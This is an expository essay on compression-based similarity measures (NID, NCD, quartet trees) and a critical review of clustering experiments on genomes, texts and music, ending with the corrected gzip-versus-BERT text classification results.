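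Compression also reflects both general and specialized ability. Tan and colleagues found that models that compress one kind of text well tend to compress every kind well, with correlations of at least 0.80. After they subtracted each model's general level, performance on scientific papers still correlated with performance on code, and performance on news with performance on fiction. Performance on code was unrelated to performance on news.

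The general factor could be another effect of scale, since larger models trained on more text improve on most tests at once. It may also be specific to the tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, point out that psychologists can relate a test to what people do in ordinary life and to how their abilities develop, whereas AI has no comparable theory. They accept that loss falls predictably with scale, but they consider it unfalsifiable that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Researchers infer this further claim from what they call the "compression hypothesis", the idea that models with a lower loss have learned how the world behind the text works. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to say in advance which abilities should appear at which loss. They can find a correlation with an average score without doing so, because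 the correlation can stay high whichever abilities improve.

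## How does clustering by compression work?

Clustering by compression uses code length to compare data, whereas the studies of language models use it to compare compressors. An ordinary file compressor such as gzip compresses each file alone and each pair of files together, and files that compress well together count as similar. *Clustering by Compression* (Cilibrasi and Vitányi, 2005) describes the method, including a search program that arranges the files in a tree.

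Most methods of sorting files use features that somebody has chosen. To sort music by genre, for example, one might measure beats per minute, which requires some knowledge of music. Clustering by compression uses no such knowledge, and the same program runs on DNA, novels and music. People show a basic kind of intelligence when they group similar things without instructions, so the method is a good test of how much compression alone can do.

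### Information distance

In the underlying theory, two objects are similar if a short program can turn each into the other. A photograph and its negative differ in every pixel, but the instruction "invert every pixel" converts either one into the other. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) contrasts this with turning a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa*, which requires a complete description of the painting.

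The information distance between x and y is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives x, and x when it receives y. The program has to work in both directions because one of them may be trivially easy. Erasing the *Mona Lisa* takes very few instructions, but that doesn't make it similar to a blank canvas. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the information distance equals the larger of the two conditional complexities:

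E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}.

The two are not added together because the same information can often serve both directions. If x and y are unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits, a third string can have a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Flipping the marked bits turns x into y and y into x, so 1,000 bits are enough for both directions.

### Normalised information distance

Information distance is absolute, which makes it misleading for objects of different sizes. The bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Haemophilus influenzae* are close relatives, but their genomes have about 4.8 million and 1.8 million letters. Most of the information distance between them comes from the extra three million letters, so *H. influenzae* would appear closer to an unrelated microbe with a genome of about its own size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *The Similarity Metric*, solved this by dividing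 by the larger of the two complexities:

NID(x,y) = E(x,y) / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalised information distance (NID) between two objects is the share of the more complex object's information that the other object doesn't supply. It is about 0 for identical objects and about 1 for objects with nothing in common.

More obvious ways of normalising don't work. Dividing by the length of the files can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from x to y is never longer than going through z. Dividing by the complexity of the pair gives two equally complex but unrelated objects a distance of 1/2, when it should be close to 1.

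The normalized information distance (NID) is universal: if any computable measure finds two objects similar, the NID between them will also be small, up to an error term. For example, if a computable measure of rhythm puts two pieces of music at a distance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the NID between them will be at most 0.3 plus an error term.

1. The theory covers only measures that are selective about what they call similar. At most 2^(d·K(x)+1) objects may lie within a distance d of x, which here means 2^301 objects within 0.3. This rules out a measure that puts everything close to everything else.
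2. Because the measure is computable, a program that receives x can list all the objects within 0.3 of it. The other piece, y, is somewhere on this list.
3. The position of y on the list takes at most 301 bits to write down. These bits and the listing program are enough to turn x into y, and the same argument works from y to x.
4. The NID is therefore at most 0.301, plus the length of the listing program divided by 1,000.

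The same argument applies to melody, spelling or any other feature that a program can measure. One pair of files may be alike in rhythm and another in melody, and the NID reflects the strongest similarity in each case.

### From the ideal to a real compressor

Nobody can compute the NID, because it is defined with Kolmogorov complexity. Real compressors give an upper bound on K(x), but most have no way to compress x "given y". A theorem about K gets around this. Apart from logarithmic terms, K(x|y) equals K(xy) − K(y), where xy is the two files joined end to end. The larger conditional complexity is therefore K(xy) minus the smaller of K(x) and K(y). Replacing K with C, the size of a compressor's output, gives the normalised compression distance (NCD):

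NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(y), C(x)}) / max{C(y), C(x)}.

Suppose that x compresses to 1,000 bytes and y to 1,200.

| Compressed size of x and y together | Calculation | NCD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 bytes | (1,500 − 1,000) / 1,200 | 0.42 |
| 2,180 bytes | (2,180 − 1,000) / 1,200 | 0.98 |

Suppose x compresses to 1,000 bytes by itself and y to 1,200. If the two compress to 1,500 bytes together, y adds only 500 bytes to the archive, a saving of 700. If they compress to 2,180 bytes together, the saving is only 20 bytes, so the files have almost nothing in common that the compressor can use.

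Real values are less spread out than this, often between 0.85 and 1.1 in Cilibrasi and Vitányi's experiments. A value above 1 means the compressor compressed the joined file slightly worse than the two files separately, which can't happen with an ideal compressor. Most of the information about which files belong together is therefore in small differences near the top of the scale.

### What gzip does

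Gzip stores data in a format called DEFLATE, which Deutsch (1996) defines in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*. Gzip first compares the upcoming text with the preceding 32,768 bytes, known as the window. If it finds a matching string of at least three bytes, it replaces the new copy with a pointer that gives the length of the match, up to 258 bytes, and how far back it starts. Huffman coding then assigns short codewords to the most frequent bytes and pointers.

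gzip detects similarity through pointers in y that refer back to x when the two are joined in one file. If two legal documents both contain "everyone has the right to", gzip can replace the phrase in the second document with a pointer to the first. If two documents describe the same event in different words, gzip will find little similarity beyond common words and phrases, because it has no information about meaning.

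A long match saves a lot of space. With the format's fixed code table, a pointer to 258 bytes that start 20,000 bytes back takes 26 bits, whereas the bytes themselves take 2,064. Suppose a 20,000-byte text compresses to 7,000 bytes, a typical rate for English. If we append a copy of the text, about 78 pointers cover the copy and add roughly 250 bytes. The text's distance from itself is therefore 250/7,000, or about 0.04.

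If the text is 40,000 bytes long, the first copy of every phrase is 40,000 bytes back, outside the window. Gzip therefore compresses the second copy almost as if it had never processed the first, and the text's distance from itself jumps to nearly 1.

The historian Chad Black ran into this problem in *Clustering with Compression for the Historian*, using descriptions of criminal cases from an archive in Ecuador, sorted by decade. The file for 1781–1790 was 231 kilobytes long. Using zlib, a software library that compresses by the same method as gzip, Black measured a distance of 0.975 between this file and itself, and 0.972 between it and the file for the following decade. By this measure, the file was more similar to the next decade's file than to itself.

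| Compressor | Limit on how far apart matches can be | Distance of the 231 KB file from itself |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (gzip's method) | 32 KB window | 0.975 |
| bzip2 | 900 KB block | 0.288 |
| lzma | Dictionary of up to 4 GB | 0.002 |

Bzip2 rearranges and compresses data in separate blocks of up to 900 kilobytes, so two files of up to 450 kilobytes each fit in one block. Lzma, which the program 7-Zip uses, can find matches much further back.

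The size limits affect practical results as well as self-comparisons. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (Borbely, 2015) used the NCD to assign malicious Android programs to four families, with one reference example for each. Accuracy with bzip2 was 29.8%, little better than guessing. It rose to 75.4% when Borbely allowed only reference examples smaller than 200 kilobytes. Cutting both files into chunks and placing similar chunks side by side before compressing raised bzip2's accuracy on the original task to 52.2%.

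### Normal compressors

The theory of the NID assumes ideal compression, so it doesn't automatically apply to the NCD. Cilibrasi and Vitányi therefore listed four conditions that a real compressor should meet, and called a compressor that meets them "normal":

- Idempotency: C(xx) = C(x), so a second copy of a file adds nothing. An empty file must also compress to nothing.
- Monotonicity: C(xy) ≥ C(x), so adding data never makes the output smaller.
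- Symmetry: C(xy) = C(yx), so the order of the files doesn't matter.
- Distributivity: C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz).

Distributivity is the least intuitive condition. It requires that if two files both overlap heavily with a third, they also overlap with each other. Suppose that x, y and z each compress to 100 bytes, and that z compressed together with either x or y takes 120 bytes. Then z shares 80 bytes of information with each of them. Distributivity requires C(xy) to be at most 140 bytes, so x and y must share at least 60 bytes.

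The conditions allow an error that grows only with the logarithm of the file's length. Cilibrasi and Vitányi proved that, within this error, the NCD of a normal compressor is a metric: identical files have a distance of 0, swapping two files doesn't change the distance between them, and the triangle inequality holds.

Cilibrasi and Vitányi expected practically all compressors in real use to be normal, but common compressors can fail the idempotency condition. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega, 2005) showed that they fail it when the files don't fit in the window. Even inside gzip's window, the compressed size added by a second copy grows in proportion to the file, because one pointer covers at most 258 bytes. Borbely tested bzip2, zlib, lzma and PPMZ, a statistical compressor with no window, on files of up to 51 megabytes. With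 all four, the size added by a second copy grew much faster than the logarithm of the file's length, though PPMZ and lzma came much closer to the ideal.

The proof that the NCD is a metric therefore doesn't strictly cover the compressors people use. The violations are slight for small files and matter little there, but they make file size an important hidden setting, along with the choice of compressor, in a method its inventors describe as free of parameters. Vitányi and colleagues acknowledge that the NCD is a family of distances, one for each compressor, and that users have to pick a suitable one. They argue that this is still easier than picking features, because users can see which compressor makes the files smallest.

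### Quasi-universality

Cilibrasi and Vitányi also proved a weaker version of universality for the NCD. Let d be any computable normalised distance of the kind the theory covers, let C be a normal compressor, and let x be the file with the larger compressed size. Then

NCD(x,y) ≤ α · d(x,y) + ε, where ε = (C(x|y) − K(x|y)) / C(x).

C(x) is the compressed size of x, and C(x|y) is the number of bits that x adds to the compressed size of y. The factor α is the largest distance from x to any file that compresses to C(x) bits or fewer, measured by the unnormalised version of d and divided by C(x). The error term ε is the number of bits that the compressor wastes by missing connections between the files, divided by C(x).

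Suppose that α is 1, two files are very similar by some measure (d = 0.2), and the larger file compresses to 1,200 bytes. If adding the larger file lengthens the smaller file's archive by 500 bytes when 200 would have been enough, ε is 300/1,200 = 0.25, and the theorem guarantees an NCD of at most 0.45. But if the compressor fails to detect the similarity and the archive grows by 1,180 bytes, ε is about 0.82, and the theorem guarantees only an NCD of at most 1.02, which is uninformative.

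Such a failure is easy to construct. If we flip each bit of a novel in binary form where the binary expansion of π has a 1, a short program can undo the change, so the NID between the novel and its scrambled copy is close to 0. But Li and colleagues point out that no standard compressor can find the regularity in the digits of π. Any of them would compress the scrambled copy no better than noise, so the NCD would be close to 1.

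Cilibrasi and Vitányi warn that the method is "bound to fail" if some texts by an author are in Unicode and others in an 8-bit encoding. A simple program can translate one encoding into the other, so the difference hardly affects the NID. Quasi-universality therefore means only that the NCD will reflect any similarity the compressor can exploit, which is much weaker than reflecting every similarity.

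### Three gaps between the NCD and the NID

Cilibrasi and Vitányi list three ways in which the NCD falls short of the ideal theory.

Even the NID is fully universal only for infinitely long data. In the example with the two pieces of music, the bound included the length of the listing program divided by 1,000. A listing program of 50 bits adds 0.05, but one of 2,000 bits adds 2, which makes the bound worthless. For files of n bits, the guarantee covers only similarity measures that a program of roughly log n bits can compute. A program that captured an expert's sense of musical style, if one is possible at all, would probably be far longer than that.

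There is also no general way to tell how far a particular NCD is from the NID, because the error term ε contains K(x|y), which is uncomputable.

Better compression may not bring the NCD closer to the NID, because the formula subtracts and divides. Here is an invented case:

| | x alone | y alone | x and y together | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal compression (K) | 500 | 500 | 750 | 0.50 |
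| Weak compressor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.50 |
| Strong compressor | 600 | 600 | 1,100 | 0.83 |

The strong compressor produces smaller output in all three cases, but it gains most on the single files and less on what they have in common, so the distance it gives is much further from the true value. Cilibrasi and Vitányi wrote that they had not noticed this effect in their experiments, and Vitányi and colleagues later expected better compressors to give better results. Whether they do is important for the claim that compression is intelligence, because if the claim is true, a better compressor should also measure similarity better.

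### The NID cannot be approximated

A program can at least approximate K from above, but it can't do the same for the NID, because the NID is a ratio. As the estimates of its numerator and denominator fall, the ratio can go up or down.

Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, proved that no procedure whose estimates only rise can approximate the NID to within a fixed margin smaller than 1/2. For procedures whose estimates only fall, they ruled out only a margin of (log n)/n, which is about 0.00002 for files of a million bits. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, ruled out every margin below 1/2 for both kinds of procedure.

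The NID runs from 0 to 1, so a program that answers 0.5 for every pair of files is never off by more than about 0.5. No computable measure, including the NCD, can guarantee anything better for all pairs. The proof resembles the one that K is uncomputable:

1. Suppose that a program F estimates the NID of every pair of strings to within 0.4.
2. Some pairs of n-bit strings have nothing in common. Their NID is close to 1, so F gives them a value of nearly 0.6 or more.
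3. Write a second program that goes through all pairs of n-bit strings in order until it reaches one to which F gives a value above 0.5, and outputs that pair.
4. Anyone who has one string of this pair can measure its length n, run the search and obtain the other string. The information distance between them is therefore at most the length of the search program, which is the same for every n.
5. The complexity of each string is about K(n), which can be as large as we like. The NID of the pair can therefore be as close to 0 as we like, although F gives it more than 0.5. This contradicts the assumption that F is never off by more than 0.4.

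A program can still converge on the NID by revising its estimates up and down forever, but there is no general way to tell when an estimate is close.

This result is about the worst case. The pairs in the proof look unrelated but come from one short recipe, much like the novel and its scrambled copy, and such pairs are probably rare among genomes or novels. So the theorem doesn't show that the NCD works badly on real files, but it does mean that the universality of the NID isn't evidence that the NCD works well. That evidence has to come from experiments.

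### From distances to a tree

A set of 40 files has 780 pairwise distances, too many to take in at a glance. Cilibrasi and Vitányi turn them into a tree with the files at the tips and three branches meeting at every fork. Similar files should end up near each other.

Their quartet method builds the tree by looking at four files at a time. Four files u, v, w and x can form two pairs in three ways, and each way has a cost, the sum of the distances within the pairs. For example:

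| Pairing | Distances within the pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| u with v, w with x | 0.40 + 0.50 | 0.90 |
| u with w, v with x | 0.90 + 0.95 | 1.85 |
| u with x, v with w | 0.92 + 0.88 | 1.80 |

Any tree that contains these four files agrees with exactly one of the pairings. It agrees with the cheapest one here if the path from u to v doesn't cross the path from w to x. The total cost of a tree, C_T, is the sum of the costs of the pairings it agrees with, over all groups of four files. If m is the total when every group has its cheapest pairing and M the total when every group has its most expensive one, the tree's fit score is

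S(T) = (M − C_T) / (M − m).

A score of 1 means that the tree has the pairing with the smallest total distance for every group. This is always possible with only four files. With more files, these pairings may not all fit in one tree, and then the best tree scores less than 1.

Finding the best tree is an NP-hard problem, for which no fast general method is known, so Cilibrasi and Vitányi use a random search. It starts with a random tree and makes one or more random changes, such as swapping two files, swapping two branches or moving a branch elsewhere. If the score improves, the search continues from the new tree, and otherwise it goes back to the old one. Most attempts make only one or two changes, but a few make many, which helps the search escape a tree that no small change can improve. For up to 40 files, it usually reached a score of at least 0.9 within half an hour. Forty files already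 contain 91,390 groups of four, and larger sets take much longer to score and tend to fit a tree less well.

S(T) measures only how faithfully the tree represents the distances. If gzip compares files too long for its window, a tree can fit the resulting distances very well and still be meaningless. A high score also doesn't show which similarity the tree reflects. Someone may want to group pieces of music by composer, but some other resemblance may affect the compressed sizes more. *Context Steering* (2025) tries to correct for this by analysing how each file affects the relations among the others and using the result to emphasise differences between known classes. This can make the groups more useful, but it requires someone to supply the classes, which the original method does not.

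## What did clustering by compression find, and where did it err?

Cilibrasi and Vitányi tried the method on genomes, languages, novels, music, handwriting and X-ray signals. The right grouping of real data is often unclear, so they first made files whose grouping they knew. Each of the 22 files started as 80 kilobytes of random bytes. They then added one to four "tags" to each file. Each tag was a fixed one-kilobyte block of random bytes, pasted in at ten random places. Files that shared more tags ended up closer together in the tree, as they should.

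Cilibrasi and Vitányi also clustered 16 files of five types: animal genes, excerpts from an English novel, music, Linux programs and compiled Java code. The tree separated the types cleanly, and they believed that no other known method could cluster such varied data as reliably. But a simple count of bytes would probably separate the types too, because DNA uses four letters, English text uses a few dozen characters and machine code uses nearly every possible byte.

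The experiments on data from a single field were harder. In the table, S(T) is the fit score of each tree.

| Files | Number | Compressor | S(T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial DNA of 23 mammals and a carp | 24 | PPMZ | 0.996 | Close relatives together, two deeper branches wrong |
| Mitochondrial DNA of fungi | 8 | PPMZ | 0.999 | Agrees with experts |
| Virus genomes | 16 | bzip2 | 0.988 | Very similar to a later expert tree |
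| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 16 | gzip | 0.928 | Mostly by region, English beside Spanish |
| Russian literature in Russian | 19 | bzip2 | 0.949 | By author, with one exception |
| Russian literature in English | 18 | bzip2 | 0.953 | Partly by translator |
| Jazz, rock and classical music | 36 | bzip2 | 0.858 | 30 pieces with their own genre |
| Handwritten 4s, 5s and 6s | 30 | PPMZ | 0.901 | 28 placed correctly |
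| X-ray signals from a microquasar | 16 | PPMZ | 0.994 | Agrees with experts |

### Signals, viruses and handwriting

One of the most impressive successes was with the microquasar GRS 1915+105, an X-ray source in our galaxy whose brightness varies in extremely complicated ways. Astronomers had cut its signal into stretches of about a minute and, with considerable effort, sorted them into about fifteen patterns using features such as the X-ray equivalent of colour. Cilibrasi and Vitányi clustered stretches from four of these patterns. (Their text mentions 12 stretches, but their tree has 16.) The tree put each pattern in its own group, although the program used no knowledge of astronomy. However, four patterns is a small test, and the others may be harder to tell apart.

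The virus experiment compared the newly sequenced SARS virus with 15 others. The resulting tree was very similar to one that medical researchers published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

For the fungi, Cilibrasi and Vitányi also built a tree from features. They counted how often each of the 4,096 possible six-letter blocks occurs in each genome and measured distances between the counts. This tree misplaced some species that the compression tree had placed correctly. Both trees had a fit score of 0.999, which confirms that the score doesn't show whether a tree is right.

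Handwriting is less suited to this method, because a compressor reads a string and a picture has two dimensions. Each image of a digit was a grid of 128 by 128 pixels, written out row by row with one character for black and another for white. Vertically adjacent pixels were therefore 129 characters apart in the file, counting the line break. PPMZ still found enough regularity to group 28 of the 30 images correctly. Using all ten digits would have required too many files for an accurate tree, so Cilibrasi and Vitányi described each image by 80 compression distances and trained a standard classifier on them. It recognised 87% of single digits, while the best specialised systems of the time were in the high nineties.

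### The mammals

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own small genome, which in mammals is about 17,000 letters long. The shortest distances between these genomes are easy to interpret:

| Pair | NCD |
|---|---|
| Brown bear and polar bear | 0.269 |
| Grey seal and harbour seal | 0.399 |
| Chimpanzee and pygmy chimpanzee | 0.441 |
| Human and chimpanzee | 0.667 |
| Human and gorilla | 0.737 |
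| Human and horse | 0.913 |
| Human and house mouse | 0.932 |
| Human and carp | 0.946 |

The tree grouped the apes, the seals, the whales and the bears correctly. There are about 6 × 10²⁶ trees with 24 tips, so luck can't explain this. But most distances are between 0.9 and 1, and the older branches depend on small differences between those distances.

One of those branches concerned a question that biologists were still debating. Living mammals are placentals (such as cats and people), marsupials (such as the opossum and the wallaroo) or monotremes (the egg-laying platypus and echidnas). Marsupials are more closely related to placentals under the Theria hypothesis, and to monotremes under the Marsupionta hypothesis. The compression tree supported Marsupionta.

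Cilibrasi and Vitányi considered this real evidence. They argued that since the method mostly confirmed what people already knew, it could also give "true support" to one side where experts disagreed. Later research contradicted them. In *Platypus and echidna genomes reveal mammalian biology and evolution*, Zhou, Shearwin-Whyatt and colleagues (2021) used much more complete genomes and found that monotremes split from the shared lineage of marsupials and placentals about 187 million years ago. A later review, *Chromosome Evolution in Amniote Vertebrates*, also groups marsupials with placentals, as Theria.

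The published distances show how weak the evidence for Marsupionta was. Take the cat, the wallaroo, the platypus and the carp. In the quartet method, the best pairing is the one with the smallest total distance:

- Wallaroo with platypus, cat with carp: 0.920 + 0.946 = 1.866
- Wallaroo with cat, platypus with carp: 0.919 + 0.954 = 1.873

The first pairing fits Marsupionta and wins by 0.007. If the house mouse replaces the cat and the opossum replaces the wallaroo, the pairing that fits Theria wins with the lower score, 1.877 to 1.894. The tree's near-perfect fit score does not show this conflict because it is a total over thousands of groups of four, most of which have no bearing on the choice between Marsupionta and Theria.

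The error probably comes from the DNA itself. Phillips and Penny (2003), in *The root of the mammalian tree inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, had already found that mitochondrial genomes differ greatly in how often they contain the letters T and C, and that this distorts the oldest branches of the tree. When they counted T and C as one letter and A and G as another, and treated different parts of the data separately, mitochondrial DNA favoured Theria. Zhong, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting the symplesiomorphy trap*, also attribute the support for Marsupionta to skewed letter frequencies in mitochondrial DNA, and note that anatomy and DNA from the cell nucleus support Theria.

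Compressors exploit regularities such as letter frequencies. A compressor that has adapted to one genome will therefore encode another with similar frequencies in slightly fewer bits, whether or not the two animals are related. The skew probably affected the compression tree too, but conventional methods made the same mistake with the same DNA, so the error wasn't due to compression alone. Phillips and Penny got a better answer with a lossy method, which discarded information that they had biological reasons to distrust.

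The tree was also wrong about rodents. It grouped primates with the ferungulates, which here include carnivores, whales and hoofed animals, and left rodents outside. Cilibrasi and Vitányi described this as the accepted view, and Vitányi and colleagues repeated it in 2008. But *OrthoMaM* (2007), which combined 118 stretches of protein-coding DNA from 12 mammals, grouped mice, rats and rabbits with the primates. This grouping appeared in every tree the researchers rebuilt from randomly resampled data (100% bootstrap support). *Unique Aspects of Human Placentation* (2021) also places rodents and primates together in one of the four major groups of placental mammals. In the 2005 distances, the house mouse is closer to the wallaroo (0.921) than to a human (0.932).

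So the method did well on undisputed relationships but got both disputed questions wrong. Two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are the cases where biologists could have learned something new from the tree.

### Authors and translators

In their literature experiment, Cilibrasi and Vitányi clustered works by Turgenev, Dostoevsky, Tolstoy, Gogol and Bulgakov. They call the grouping of the Russian originals perfect, but their figure shows an exception. Three of Tolstoy's four works are side by side, while *The Cossacks* is on the far side of Gogol's works, next to Bulgakov's, so no branch contains all four of Tolstoy's works and nothing else. Still, the program placed 18 of 19 works beside others by the same author, which is a very good result given that it had no information about Russian.

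The English translations of mostly the same works gave a different tree, grouped largely by translator rather than author. C. J. Hogarth's translations of Gogol's *Dead Souls*, Tolstoy's *Youth*, and Dostoevsky's *The Gambler* and *Poor Folk* are next to one another. Five translations by Constance Garnett, of three different authors, are also together except for one book by another translator among them. Bulgakov's three works still stayed together, even though each had a different translator. The English tree's fit score was slightly higher than the Russian one's, so a user could not have detected this change from the score.

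A translator chooses every word of the English text and tends to reuse the same phrases, so two books compress together far better when they share a translator than when they share only a theme or a similar kind of hero.

### English among the Romance languages

The language experiment used translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into four European, eight African and four American languages. Each file fit in gzip's window. The clustering grouped Dutch with German, but English with Spanish. English is a Germanic language, like Dutch and German, but it later took many words from French and Latin. A legal text such as the Declaration probably contains more of these words than everyday speech does.

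In 2005 Cilibrasi and Vitányi counted the European groups as correct, noting that up to 40% of English words come from Latin. Three years later Vitányi and colleagues called the classification of English historically erroneous. Both descriptions are defensible, because the tree places English correctly by vocabulary but not by descent.

Vitányi and colleagues also thought that the tree put two African languages, Dendi and Somali, somewhat too close to the American ones. But their expectation that African languages would group together was as much at fault as the tree, because languages from the same continent can belong to different families. Somali belongs to the same family as Arabic and Hebrew, and has no established relationship to the Bantu languages in the sample.

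### The strongest regularity may not be the one wanted

In these examples the distance reflected the strongest regularity that the compressor could detect in each pair of files. Vitányi and colleagues defend this by saying that algorithms without features or parameters "cannot mind read", so someone who wants to sort cars by colour should do that directly. The method is for exploring data whose important features nobody knows yet.

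This is a fair defence of the method as a tool for exploration, but it concedes much of the method's value as evidence. A tree may reflect ancestry, borrowed words or letter frequencies, so a user has to find out which of these it reflects before drawing any conclusion about ancestry.

In the experiment with classical, jazz and rock music, ten of the 12 pieces in each genre were in the same part of the tree, far better than chance. But one of the four pieces from Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* was among the jazz and another was among the rock. Cilibrasi and Vitányi got the same anomaly with other compressors and could not explain it. In a smaller experiment with 12 classical pieces, the only oddity was that Chopin's Prelude No. 15 was closer to Bach than to Chopin's other preludes. They took this as a discovery, since musicians consider that prelude the most eccentric of the set. It may be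 one, but explanations of this kind are easy to find once the tree is known. A misplaced piece can always count as an error of the method or as a hidden similarity, and the tree doesn't show which it is.

People have a similar problem when they sort things without instructions, and a person might well group novels by their English style. But a person can then sort the same books by author, period or plot, depending on the purpose of the grouping. The NCD formula has no input for that purpose. This is a serious omission under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and a stronger compressor would not fix it.

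### The same text in two encodings

Sometimes the wanted regularity is present but the compressor can't detect it. Cilibrasi and Vitányi predicted such a failure for texts in different character encodings. An 8-bit encoding stores the word "the" as three bytes, one for each letter. A common 16-bit form of Unicode stores it as six, with a zero byte beside every letter. Gzip needs at least three matching bytes in a row, so it finds no match between the two versions of any word, and the same novel in both encodings looks like two unrelated files.

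Different alphabets cause the same trouble. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a reader who knows both recognises the same sentence at once. An ordinary file compressor such as gzip can match almost nothing between the two versions except spaces and punctuation, because it cannot find or use the short table of letters that connects them.

### What preprocessing adds

Converting all the files to one encoding solves the problem in moments, but somebody first has to notice it and know that the encoding doesn't matter. Cilibrasi and Vitányi say openly that their success "depends strongly on the judicious use of encoding". The preparation of the music files was the most elaborate:

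1. They used MIDI files, which list the notes of a piece, because digitised sound recordings were too sensitive to the details of the conversion.
2. They removed titles, composers' names, instruments and changes of tempo.
3. They divided time into steps of 0.05 seconds.
4. They numbered the notes of each track from its most frequent note, so that the same melody in a higher or lower key gives the same numbers.
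5. They put the tracks in order of average volume, with the loudest first.

Every step removes differences that a person has judged irrelevant. The fourth, for example, depends on knowing that a tune remains the same tune in another key. A compressor would find few matches between the original notes of a piece in C major and those of the same piece in D major. The method needs no list of musical features, as its inventors say, but preparing the files takes a good deal of musical knowledge.

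Vitányi and colleagues describe SID, a system that uses a similar method to detect plagiarism in students' Java assignments. Students can disguise a copy by renaming variables or adding useless lines, so SID first converts each program into a sequence of basic symbols. It then uses a specially built compressor that can match passages anywhere in the file, even if the match is only approximate. In field tests, SID was competitive with other systems and harder to fool with irrelevant code. Its designers achieved this by building their knowledge of how students cheat into both the preprocessing and the compressor.

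The results still have value, since people also rely on eyes and ears that filter what reaches the brain. But they came only partly from compression, and a fair account of what the method achieved without knowledge has to exclude what its users' knowledge contributed.

### Steering the distance

Researchers still use the NCD. *Context Steering* lists applications to documents, medical signals, genomes, music, images, video and graph matching. Most feed the distances into the quartet method or into a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new file the label of the most similar known files. The paper reports that these direct uses can work well in simple cases but get worse as the number of files and classes grows.

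Its own remedy is to choose what the distances should reflect. The procedure starts with the usual table of distances between all pairs of files, but treats each row as a description of one file. Using files whose classes are known, it keeps only the columns that separate those classes. It also discards sample files that fit the intended grouping badly, and checks the result with ordinary hierarchical clustering. To sort novels by author, a user could in principle keep the reference texts whose distances separate authors and drop those whose distances separate translators. New files then need to be compared only with the remaining references.

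The paper reports good results on text and real-world audio, but the remaining columns are effectively features. The 80 distances in the handwriting experiment played much the same role. The method started without features but ends up using them when the task requires a particular kind of similarity.

*Context Steering* also complicates the hope for better compressors. It concludes that as a measure gets better at finding shared regularities, it becomes less specific, until every pair of files is similar in some way, each pair for a different reason.

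## Does a better compressor classify better?

If compression measures understanding, a stronger compressor should make the NCD a better measure of similarity. Trees are a poor way to test this because the right tree is often in dispute. Classification is easier to score because every text has a known label, such as sport or business. A program predicts the label of a new text from labelled examples.

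### Gzip against BERT

In *Less is More*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022) classified texts with gzip and about fifteen lines of Python. Their program measures the NCD between a new text and every labelled text, then picks the most common label among the k nearest.

They compared this program with several neural networks, including BERT, a 109-million-parameter language model that Google had trained on a large body of English text. Gzip appeared to beat BERT on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training text: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, short Filipino texts about dengue fever, and Chinese news spelled in Latin letters. On Kinyarwanda news, for example, the reported accuracies were 89.1% for gzip and 83.8% for BERT. The version published in 2023, *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, attracted a lot of attention within days.

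The blog post *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023) reports that Ken Schutte soon pointed out that the scores were wrong. The experiments used k = 2, which is an odd choice because the second-nearest text either has the same label as the nearest and adds nothing, or has a different label and creates a tie. The scoring program broke each tie in favour of the correct label, which a real classifier can't do because it doesn't have access to that label. The program therefore measured top-two accuracy, giving credit whenever either of the two nearest texts had the right label.

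*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) recalculated the results with fair rules. If only the nearest text counts, gzip's accuracy on Kinyarwanda news drops to 83.5%, so in 5.6% of cases only the second-nearest text had the right label. After the correction, gzip was behind BERT on all three African languages. The Filipino result was meaningless because the test texts seem to have been identical to the training texts, so the program only had to find the copy. Opitz did not rescore the Chinese news.

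Part of the claim was still correct. With only five labelled examples per category, gzip beat BERT on Kinyarwanda news (34.0% against 24.0%) and narrowly on Swahili news, but not on Kirundi news.

### Counting words instead

Opitz also tested two methods without compression to see whether it was needed at all. The first, which we'll call word overlap, ignores punctuation, capitalization and words of three letters or fewer, then finds the share of distinct words that the two texts have in common. The distance is one minus that share. If one text has ten distinct words, the other has eight, and they share three, there are 15 distinct words in total and the distance is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. The second method trains a simple linear classifier on word counts, giving less weight to words that occur in many texts.

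| Method | Kinyarwanda (%) | Kirundi (%) | Swahili (%) | Mean of seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, original scoring | 89.1 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 82.0 |
| gzip, nearest text only | 83.5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 75.4 |
| Word overlap, nearest text only | 84.5 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Trained word counts | 88.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| BERT | 83.8 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 88.1 |

Word overlap was slightly better than gzip on six of the seven datasets, and much faster. With 100 labelled examples per category on DBpedia, a set of short encyclopaedia entries, gzip took almost 16 hours to classify the test texts and word overlap took about five minutes. A classifier trained on word counts was nearly as accurate as BERT on average, and more accurate on all three African languages. It also beat gzip and BERT on those languages with only five examples per category.

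The original paper showed signs of this. A word-count classifier beat gzip on four of the seven datasets that Jiang and colleagues considered similar to ordinary training text, even though the scoring favoured gzip. The blog post *gzip knn* (2023) also prefers the classic word-count method.

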